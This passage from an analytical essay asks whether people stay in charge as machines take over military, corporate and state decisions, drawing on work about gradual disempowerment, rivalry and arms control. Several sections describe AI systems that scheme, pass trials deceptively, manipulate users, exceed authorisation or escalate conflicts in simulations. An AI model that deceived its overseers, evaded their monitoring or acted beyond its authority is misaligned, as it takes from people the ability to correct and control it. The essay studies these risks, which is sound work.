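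If two equally strong machine-led armies fight, each has an even chance of winning, but people don't make the main decisions in either army. A government could put people back in charge of its own army, but this would reduce its chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive wars are, measured by m. Suppose human corrections and delays make its army 5% weaker than an otherwise equal enemy. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 49% at m = 1, to 44% at m = 5 and to 26% at m = 20. Many governments would accept a 49% chance in return for keeping control of their own army, but few would accept 26%.

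## Who is in charge when machines make the decisions

Ministers and shareholders routinely delegate decisions to people who know more than they do, and they are still in charge. Likewise, a government does not give up control merely by letting machines run its army. The fifth premise of the displacement argument depends on the opposite assumption, that leaders who delegate decisions no longer lead.

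### What leaders have to keep

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person can therefore lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. AI Impacts opens its argument with the example of driving, which machines may soon do so well that human control of a car becomes "disadvantageous and rare". The passenger in a driverless car no longer steers, but she still decides to go to the airport.

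Directing an army or a firm involves five steps, and machines can take over some of them more safely than others:

| Step | What a machine can do | What people lose if it does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Turn a broad aim into detailed targets | The choice of what the army or firm is for |
| Producing options | Nearly all of it | Any option the machine leaves out |
| Approving | Routine decisions within agreed limits | The chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect |
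| Monitoring | Collect and summarise reports | Independent knowledge of how things are going |
| Revoking | Carry out the order to stop | The power to correct everything else |

People can stay in charge even if machines produce the options and do most of the approving. A board whose staff propose every investment is still in charge if it can ask for different proposals and replace the staff. But it also needs some reports on how the investments turned out from people other than the staff, or it can't know when to step in.

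Aims are harder to separate from the rest than they appear in the table. "Win the war at an acceptable cost" doesn't specify how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth. A machine that answers such questions thousands of times will decide much of what the war is fought for, even if a cabinet wrote the original aim. Chin and colleagues therefore also require that lower-level goals fit the higher-level ones, and that people can reset goals as they go along.

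The ability to revoke a delegation matters most, since it lets people repair mistakes in all the other steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the same criterion. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. The paper counts them as permanently disempowered only if they lose that ability for good, not if they become dependent or lose control temporarily.

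People can keep the formal power to take decisions back from machines and still find it too harmful to use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Firms first hand AI systems their emails and administration, then whole departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money. Meanwhile, people forget how to do the work. Eventually, switching the systems off would cut off people's own livelihoods, much as switching off the power grid would.

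No modern country can do without electricity, but governments still regulate power companies and can put a failing one under new management without interrupting the supply. People who depend on machines in general may likewise be able to replace any particular machine, but they need a second supplier and staff who understand the work well enough to manage the change.

### How much one person can check

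Having people approve every decision would be the simplest way to keep them in charge, but machines soon make too many for people to review. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. If a firm's machines make 100,000 decisions a day, checking them all would take 417 reviewers.

Reviewing 0.24% of decisions is less useless than it sounds. If the reviewer picks them at random, 240 cases give a fair estimate of the error rate, however many decisions there are in total. Auditors and opinion pollsters rely on the same principle. Rare mistakes are the problem:

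| Share of decisions that are bad | Bad decisions per day | Chance that the reviewer sees one that day | Average wait until the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 91% | about 1 day |
| 0.1% | 100 | 21% | about 5 days |
| 0.01% | 10 | 2.4% | about 42 days |

In the last row, about 420 bad decisions take effect before the reviewer comes across one. The table also assumes that she recognises every bad decision she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the wait doubles to 84 days.

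A second program could choose which cases she sees. If it put five of the ten bad decisions among her 240, she could stop five a day. But she would be relying on one machine to check another, and the two may make the same mistakes. In the study of medical diagnosis, language models shared mistakes with one another more than with physicians.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards works well where mistakes can be undone, as when a bank reverses a wrongly refused loan a month later. For irreversible decisions, such as air strikes, a person has to step in beforehand. That is possible only if there are few such decisions, as with the use of nuclear weapons, or if there is time, which an air-defence crew seldom has. A leader who wants to keep control therefore has to choose which decisions most need a person's attention. For the rest, she can set rules in advance and check how they work out.

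### Directing someone more capable

Harry Truman had been an artillery captain in the First World War and knew far less about commanding armies than General Douglas MacArthur, whom he dismissed in April 1951. MacArthur wanted to extend the Korean War to China and had publicly challenged the policy of keeping it limited. Truman only needed to know that MacArthur was pursuing a different aim, which newspapers had reported and which he could recognize without being the better general. He also needed a replacement, and General Matthew Ridgway was already commanding the Eighth Army in Korea.

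Shareholders are in a similar position. Most of them could not run the companies they own, and many own small stakes in hundreds of companies. They elect directors who can dismiss the chief executive, they get accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and they can sell their shares. The chief executive also has a salary and a reputation to lose, and may go to prison for fraud.

These arrangements fail when the information is false. The American energy company Enron reported large profits it had not made, and its auditor approved the accounts. Its shareholders had all their usual rights until the company went bankrupt in December 2001, but they learned too late that they had reason to use them.

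Machines are in some ways easier to test and replace than managers. A firm can give a candidate system last year's decisions and compare its answers with what happened, or run the same decision a thousand times with small changes. No employer can do that with a manager. A firm can also replace a machine without negotiating severance pay or dealing with its friends on the board.

Other safeguards also weaken when machines make the decisions. The threat of prison doesn't deter a machine. A human chief executive needs thousands of employees to carry out a plan, and any of them may refuse or go to the police, but a firm run by machines has few people who could do either. Replacing a system may also change less than it seems to, because if every available system comes from the same few models, the new one may have the same fault as the old one. Similarly, replacing MacArthur would not have helped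 Truman if the next general had also wanted to extend the war.

### The case that people stay in control

AI Impacts objects that people don't lose power to the superior software they own. This holds for payroll programs, which calculate better than any employee but haven't taken control of any firm. They are good evidence that superior ability doesn't by itself give a machine power.

A payroll program is weaker evidence about machines that take over general management. It does one task, which its owner chose, and employees complain if their pay is wrong. It also doesn't talk to its owner. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines AI assistants that give their users biased information and manipulate their emotions. In his scenario, the users hand over more and more responsibility until the assistants are effectively in control of large corporations.

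The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI even if it becomes much more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) illustrates this with software engineering. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems and answering for the result. AI speeds up the writing, but that was only about a third of the work. Narayanan compares the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. He also compares the change to the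 move from rowing boats to modern ships, where nobody rows but dozens of people may have specialised jobs in steering and navigation.

The one-third figure complicates his argument. If a project takes 30 days and AI reduces the 10 days of coding to nothing, the other 20 days remain, so the team's output can rise by at most half. People keep their jobs because the rest of the work depends on them. But a rival that also let machines decide and deliver could finish much faster, so the same bottleneck gives firms a reason to remove people from the remaining work.

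Narayanan thinks machines are too unreliable for this for now. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could then automate those. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties at once: being general-purpose, being automated, and being used where mistakes have serious consequences.

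If people keep the job because machines are unreliable, they could lose it as machines improve. Narayanan's other reasons are more durable. Some decisions have no right answer for a machine to learn, and societies can choose where to allow automation. He considers a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people already dystopian, whether or not the AI has good aims, and he wants policy to prevent it. To that extent, human control is a goal he wants people to work for, and he says it is not guaranteed. He also limits his claims to a world without a sudden break in AI progress, such as one caused by systems that improve themselves. The original essay also acknowledges uncertainty about what comes after the world it describes.

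Critics doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they will turn to when machines replace that too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control is enough to keep people safe from an AI whose aims differ from theirs. The crane analogy also makes control look easier than it may be, because a crane's operator can see where the load is going and the crane has no plan of its own.

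### What it means for a machine to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems.

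A researcher who leads a project usually chooses the methods, divides up the work and decides what to try next. By that standard, Claude may well lead a quarter of the work. A research director leads in a different sense, because she decides which projects to run and can end them. Anthropic's managers still do that for all the company's research. The 26% figure therefore measures how much machines have taken over producing options and making routine decisions, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could still stop them.

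It would be more informative to know how often the supervisors changed or stopped what Claude was doing, and how often they were right to. If they almost never intervene, either Claude makes few mistakes or the supervisors miss them, and the percentage is the same in both cases. Supervision also has to work in practice, and in 2026 AI agents at more than one company did more than people had authorised.

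### The child who inherits a company

People may be unable to tell whether a machine deserves its authority. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrates this with an eight-year-old heir who must hire someone to run his company without seeing CVs or calling former employers. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help him. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases him now, or "schemers", who want the company for themselves.

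Cotra goes through three ways in which the child could choose:

- He could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but he doesn't know enough to recognise a good plan.
- He could pick the one who decides most like him, but a company run as an eight-year-old would run it will soon fail.
- He could give each of them a trial period and choose the one with the best results. A schemer will behave perfectly until the trial is over.

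Developers face a similar problem, because they train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them. In Cotra's example, a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make money might learn to put customers into a Ponzi scheme, where returns look excellent until the money is gone. If the developers discover this and punish it, the model may become honest or better at hiding what it does, and they could find it hard to tell which.

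The analogy assumes that there are schemers among the applicants. Cotra reports that optimists doubt this, because they think models may have no long-term goals, or that training will most easily produce models that do roughly what people meant. The analogy also gives the child nobody to ask, whereas Truman had newspapers and other generals, and Enron's investors eventually had journalists and a whistleblower. Optimists think AI systems could provide this kind of information by reporting one another's misconduct in return for rewards. Pessimists reply that schemers would prefer to cooperate with each other once they were collectively stronger than people.

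The child and the shareholder differ mainly in how much outside help they have. As machines become more capable, more of that help would have to come from other machines, so it matters a great deal whether those machines are really independent. Competition between AI companies might help keep them independent, if their systems don't learn the same habits from the same data.

A child who hires a trustworthy adult to manage his affairs still has to learn enough to take over one day. The child will grow up, but people may never become as capable as their machines. Even if those machines were trustworthy, people would then depend on them indefinitely, and on nobody replacing them with worse ones.

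### Gradual disempowerment in the economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no machine schemes against them. Economies and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither could function without people. Machines could end this dependence. The paper also applies the argument to culture, but the economy and the state matter most for who leads firms and armies.

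Kulveit and colleagues start their analysis of the economy with the circular flow of money. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people have money because firms need their work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century. If machines replace workers, wages shrink and people have less influence over what firms produce. They also lose the power to strike.

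Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push people out of decisions too, because they expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind. Employers face taxes and safety rules for human workers that hardly apply to machines, and machines are also cheap to copy. The paper doesn't estimate how fast this would happen. The AI-run shop and café lost money, which suggests that it has not happened yet in retail.

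They describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but direct an ever smaller part of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author presents as very rough notes, disputes that people would lose economic power if they lost their wages. On its account, when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines did earn wages, competition from newly built machines might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. There is also no obvious reason why competition would lead to machines owning anything, since a human owner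 can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible for her without oversight.

This is a strong reply about ownership, and it fits the theory of market selection, in which an owner who follows a better machine's advice survives as well as the machine would. But an owner who exercises no oversight keeps only the proceeds. She still directs the firm if she can find out what it is doing and change it, but finding out may be hard if she never looks. *What Success Might Look Like* describes an owner, Alice, who remains meaningfully in control of a company run by superintelligent AI. The scenario is meant to illustrate a good outcome and doesn't explain how to reach it.

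Who is in charge depends partly on whether the law lets machines own capital. If it did, small differences in saving would compound. Suppose human owners spend 3% of their wealth each year while machines reinvest everything. Even if both earned the same returns, people's wealth relative to the machines' would halve about every 23 years.

### Gradual disempowerment in the state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need has made states more responsive. A government that wants educated workers and willing soldiers has reason to provide schools and political rights. The paper identifies three ways in which AI could weaken this:

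- Taxes would come mainly from the profits of AI, so governments would have less reason to care whether citizens prosper.
- Automated police forces and armies would not refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do when a government tells them to fire on a crowd. Surveillance could stop protests before they began.
- AI systems that draft and interpret laws could make them too complex for people to follow without more AI.

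States would have their own reasons to let machines make decisions. They compete with one another, machines cost less than officials, and rulers may prefer staff who can't build power of their own. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant.

Some evidence for the claim about taxes comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent much of its oil money on jobs and services for citizens. But those citizens have little say in government, so the two monarchies fit relative disempowerment better than absolute. Norway also earns a great deal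 from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil and remains a democracy. This suggests that people can keep political power they no longer earn through their work if they secured it beforehand.

The tax illustrates a difficulty that Kulveit and colleagues raise. If the state taxes machines and distributes the money, people keep an income. This solves the economic problem but makes the political one more important, because people depend on the state for that income and the state no longer depends on them.

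*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate legal form for AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax the machines' earnings and help those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would ask why a government should go on respecting those votes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when law can protect people from an AI that does not care about them:

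AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of a conflict > the share of resources people need

As machines take over more work, their dependence on people approaches zero, and people are protected only by what the machines would lose in a conflict. The paper notes that people keep some leverage if they control the chips and data centres that AI needs. This argument applies to an AI that pursues its own interests, so it is not a reason against relying on law to govern machines that pursue their owners' goals.

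### Who would still hold power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state, but sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies should lose theirs. These leaders are few, they have strong reasons to keep control, and if their machines are honest, they will be warned in time. A small group of people would then probably hold power. The paper guesses that either this outcome or a disaster caused by machines with the wrong aims is about ten times as likely as all people losing power to machines that do what they are told.

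If a few dozen people controlled the armies and firms, humans would still lead them, so the fifth premise of the displacement argument would be false. But almost everyone else would have lost any part in directing them, and many would also have lost their work. Whether human control is reassuring therefore depends on how many people share it.

The same author also questions whether delegation is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and machines that really shared human aims might serve people better than human leaders, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. Problems that grow slowly also leave time to respond, unlike a sudden seizure of power. But people can respond only while they can still take decisions back, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become harder at each stage.

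The author then tries to construct the most convincing scenario in which even the powerful lose control. About 20 competing companies have AI systems that don't seek power but also don't quite do what people want. Using these systems is profitable, so users come to believe that it is fine for machines to follow their own preferences. They choose assistants that play down the long-term risks, and they treat warnings as insults. A minority who want honest machines keep some wealth, but their share shrinks. The owners keep the right to switch the machines off but never find the right moment to do it.

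Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of influence before it gets that far. Governments could track what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Both figures could rise a lot while people could still fully reverse course, so governments would also need to know the cost of taking decisions back from an AI system. A firm could measure this by replacing its main AI system for a week every year, with another supplier's system or its own staff, and recording how much business it lost.

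## Whether rivals can hold back from using better machines

A firm that takes decisions back from its machines may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and an army that does the same may lose a war. According to the displacement argument, whoever holds back always loses, so everyone eventually uses the better machine. Whether that is true depends on how much a competitor loses by using the worse method, and on whether rivals can hold back together.

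### Dafoe's theory of rivalry

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls his version of this idea military-economic adaptationism. Societies can try many ways of living, but all need resources, which societies compete for through trade and war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalls a historian's remark that technology merely opens a door, and replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

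He describes this selection as layered. A workshop can build whatever its owners like, but if they want their product everywhere, they need money, so they have to survive in a market. A rich society can still lose a war, so military competition limits what markets can sustain. Much of this selection happens through people anticipating failure. Governments buy weapons because they can imagine being defeated, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. Rivalry can therefore change what states do even in a long peace.

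Dafoe thinks the theory holds for whole civilisations over long periods, and much less for a particular decision. He compares historians who study inventors at close range to scientists who study ripples in a pond. The scientists would see the effects of wind and stones but no sign that the Moon moves water, even though it causes the tides. If he is right, his theory is little help in predicting whether a given army will still have human commanders in twenty years.

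Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the country lost the technology, though other historians have found that lords kept muskets and some gunsmiths kept working. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry.

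Outsiders decided when Japan stopped holding back, as the theory predicts. But it had held back for more than 200 years, partly because the sea made it hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin points out. When it stopped, new human rulers replaced the old ones. Japan needed steamships and cannon to keep its independence, but it did not have to let machines make its decisions.

Choosing a case after its outcome is known can make that outcome look more certain than it was. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can explain events this way without noticing. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, although politicians can still win support for a reform by claiming that an adversary is getting ahead.

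### Twenty technologies over two centuries

Dafoe's theory implies that states should adopt new technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the yearly growth in units of each technology per person in each country, and stopped counting a technology once it was going out of date.

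They measured rivalry indirectly, by how unevenly states shared the world's power. Each state's share is its average share of six resources: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. If s is a state's share and n the number of states, then

concentration = √[(sum of all s² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The measure of power concentration is 0 when all states are equally powerful and 1 when one state has all the power. Milner and Solstad argue that low concentration means more competition, because more states are strong enough to threaten one another. Disputes and wars were more common in periods of low concentration.

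When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in the use of a technology rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, cutting the doubling time from about 16 years to about 12. The effect was about a fifth larger with televisions and cash machines excluded, since these are of little use against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

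Sweden's railways illustrate how this could work. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for more than 25 years, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Supporters compared railways to fortifications, parliament soon agreed to pay, and by the early 1870s railways took nearly 15% of government revenue. The new factor was fear of war, since officials had known for years that trains could carry troops.

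These results support a weaker claim than the one the displacement argument depends on. Adoption slowed when rivalry was weak, but it did not stop. By the same estimate, growth would still be about 2.9% a year if concentration rose by one standard deviation. People buy tractors and telephones for their own reasons, so useful machines would keep spreading without rivalry. All the variables together also account for only about 9% of the variation in how fast a particular country took up a particular technology, and countries under the same pressure adopted at very different rates.

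Milner and Solstad also acknowledge that power and technology are hard to separate, since a country with many factories scores highly on both. The results held when they removed steel and energy from the measure. A harder problem is that concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the tens of thousands of observations contain fewer than 200 separate values of it. The pattern also appears in yearly world averages, but other things that changed slowly over the same two centuries could have contributed to it. The twenty technologies also did not include any that chose a country's aims or commanded its army.

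### How long a worse method survives

About half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* (2007), but conquest has rarely ended a state since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition drove it out seven months later. If these were the only two cases among an average of 150 states over 80 years, a state's risk of conquest would be about one in 6,000 a year. Even if a worse method of making decisions multiplied that risk by twenty, to one in 300, about half the states that used it would still exist after two centuries.

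The risk of conquest was low in the past, but it may be higher for a state that deliberately falls behind. Some states survived because they copied their rivals in time, and others because they had nuclear weapons or strong allies. Fazal attributes much of the low risk to a norm against conquest, and Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv in 2022 suggests that this norm may be weakening. States also suffer defeats short of conquest. Since 1945, foreign powers have replaced governments more often than they have annexed countries, and a president who fears losing office may not care that the state would survive.

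Firms fail much more often than states, but bad ones can last for years too. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but many stay open because they have loyal customers, a good location or little competition.

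Syverson had earlier studied ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too quickly to be transported far. Where many plants were close together, builders could easily switch supplier, and fewer plants were very unproductive. The pressure on unproductive firms therefore depends on how easily their customers can leave. A local builder run by people may last for decades against rivals with better machines, while a firm that sells forecasts online may last only months, because its customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon.

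Whether a less efficient firm survives also depends on the size of its rivals' advantage. If the best firm makes a product for $5 and the worst for $10, both can survive at a price of $11. If machine-led firms cut the cost to $1 and can supply everyone, the price may fall to $2, and the human-led firm will need customers who want something other than a low price. Syverson's figures come from firms that were all led by people, so they cannot show how often competition would produce a gap this large.

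An army may be able to wait longer than a firm before adopting better machines. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armies broadly but late, and largely through civilian industry. If so, a country could use AI in its factories, keep people in command of its army, and lose little at first. If it also kept AI out of its factories, it would be in more danger, because it would lack the industry to catch up militarily.

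### When holding back pays

Rivals can also reduce the pressure by agreeing to hold back. Suppose two states each choose whether to let a machine command their forces. These are one state's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival uses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State uses the machine** | 5 | 1 |

The state gains by using the machine whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival uses the machine too. Both therefore use it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It matches the displacement argument, in which sensible people give up control one after another.

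Real rivals meet again, so each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does and to use the machine for ever after it catches the other cheating. Let w be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Joint restraint is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good if

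3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/2

Restraint can last if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A round is the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. Leaders who value next year at 90% of this year could keep to the bargain with rounds of up to six and a half years.

All this assumes that the rival always notices. If it catches a cheat in only a share q of rounds, the condition becomes w ≥ 1/(1 + q):

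| Chance of catching a cheat in each round | Weight the next round must have |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 0% | No weight below 1 is enough |

A bigger prize for cheating has a similar effect. With perfect detection, raising the payoff for cheating from 5 to 21 raises the weight each side must put on the future from 0.5 to 0.9. If one round of cheating lets a state win the war outright, the loser cannot punish it later, so the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. Repetition also doesn't guarantee restraint even where it makes restraint possible, because the game has another stable outcome in which both sides use machines from the start, each expecting the other to.

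The payoff of 1 for joint use needs justification, since two equally good machines might cancel each other out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A later study of twelve models had similar results. The simulations are weak evidence of how a government would use a newer model, but they give both sides a reason to fear what would happen if both delegated decisions to machines. Commanders would lose this reason to hold back if they came to trust their machines completely.

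### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors usually look for something physical. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from the outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons given off by their different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. Researchers studying a model's internal workings do not yet have methods that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

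A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can be physically identical to one that doesn't. Even a perfect reading of its code would soon go out of date, because a crew could change the setting after the inspectors leave, much as Patriot crews switch between modes. Armies also have a good reason to keep their code secret, since an enemy who has read it can look for ways to fool the weapon. For these reasons, q is low in the game.

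Rivals could verify a limit on training the largest AI models more easily than a promise to keep people in command. Training these models requires data centres full of specialised chips. The data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide from satellites. But the limit would not cover models that already exist, and these may be good enough to run a weapon.

Negotiators also have less time than they had with missiles. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades under government leadership, whereas private companies lead in AI and release new models every few months. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* discusses confidence-building measures as a first step. States would tell each other about their military AI without agreeing to limits. Even good verification would not be enough to keep limits in place. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads,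 expired in February 2026, although both countries knew how to count warheads.

### Lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons

In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban has largely held, but armies gave up little by accepting it. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, they had other ways of disabling soldiers, and none of them wanted its own troops blinded. The ban shows that states can renounce an effective weapon, but it is weak evidence about whether they would renounce one that could win them a war.

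The landmine ban is a better test of this, because mines are cheap and useful against an invasion. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale, five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said it would suspend its obligations under the treaty.

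The withdrawals from the mine treaty fit Dafoe's theory, in which a choice lasts until a stronger pressure ends it. Russia's neighbours had held back alone while they thought an attack unlikely, and they left when they came to fear one. Most parties to the treaty face no such neighbour and have stayed in it. The withdrawals were not a failure of the bargain in the repeated game, because Russia had never promised to hold back.

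Talks on regulating autonomous weapons have moved more slowly than the weapons' development. Governments began the talks in Geneva in 2014, under the same convention that produced the laser ban. On 21 November 2026, after five days of argument at a review conference, they agreed to work on an international pact over the next two years. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The pact may not be binding. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down".

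The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the countries reluctant to join a pact are those that have the technology. A state without such weapons gives up little by banning them and gains some protection, so its vote for a ban is weak evidence that it would hold back if it had them. Nor does opposing a treaty prove that a state would not hold back. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

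The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the talks would sort weapons into those that states can prohibit and those they can only regulate. Even a successful pact would therefore deal with how weapons choose and attack targets, and a government could comply with it fully while still letting a machine plan the campaign.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

States have made their strongest promises of human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that people would keep control of decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Lima. Russia did not join either statement, and neither statement provides for inspections.

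These promises may last without inspections because a country gains so little by breaking them. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate even after its cities and air bases are destroyed, so it does not need to launch within seconds. A machine that decides faster gives it hardly any advantage, while one false alarm could lead to its destruction. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with Perimeter, a system built in case an attack killed the leadership. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

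A promise that a person will make the final decision leaves out much of what leads up to that decision. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces relies on AI to sort incoming information and also covers nuclear command and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*. Suppose a president has ten minutes, and a machine has already interpreted the radar data, estimated the enemy's intentions and listed the options. The president still decides, as promised, but may have no independent way to tell whether the warning is real.

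### Rules that keep people at work

A government can impose the same rule on all competitors within its country, but no one can do this between countries. American and European rules require two pilots on large airliners, although the autopilot does most of the flying. An airline that kept a second pilot when its rivals did not would have higher costs, but because the r

ule applies to all of them, none loses customers to another. If the second pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, each passenger pays $2 an hour.

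Aircraft makers and some airlines have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 a study for the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that current cockpits could not make this as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The rule requiring two pilots is therefore justified by safety and may be dropped once machines improve, though voters who are afraid to fly without pilots could press governments to keep it.

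Radiologists are a less clear case. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because machines would soon read scans better. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), an article in Works in Progress, that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret mammograms, and insurers are wary of covering a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. But radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, and cheaper scans have led to more scanning. They might have kept their jobs without any rule, as bank tellers did for decades.

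Bargaining power helps protect dockworkers' jobs on the American East and Gulf coasts. Their union went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its contract, which runs until 2030, forbids fully automated terminals, although Rotterdam has had automated terminals since the 1990s. The contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company can't avoid it by unloading at the next harbour. Most cargo for New York can't go to Rotterdam instead, and American customers bear the extra cost.

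Rules that keep people in jobs work as long as they apply to all the competitors. If a country banned automated trading, much of the trading would probably move abroad. Two armies at war have no common government to enforce such rules. Rules can therefore keep pilots and dockworkers employed for a very long time, but they protect a general's job much less. Protecting a job also doesn't necessarily preserve the person's contribution to it. For example, a doctor could stay employed while signing every diagnosis that a machine suggests.

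### The AI companies' proposals to slow down

In 2026 the companies that build the machines began to ask for restraint, after recently moving away from it. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The displacement argument would predict this of a company that fears its rivals.

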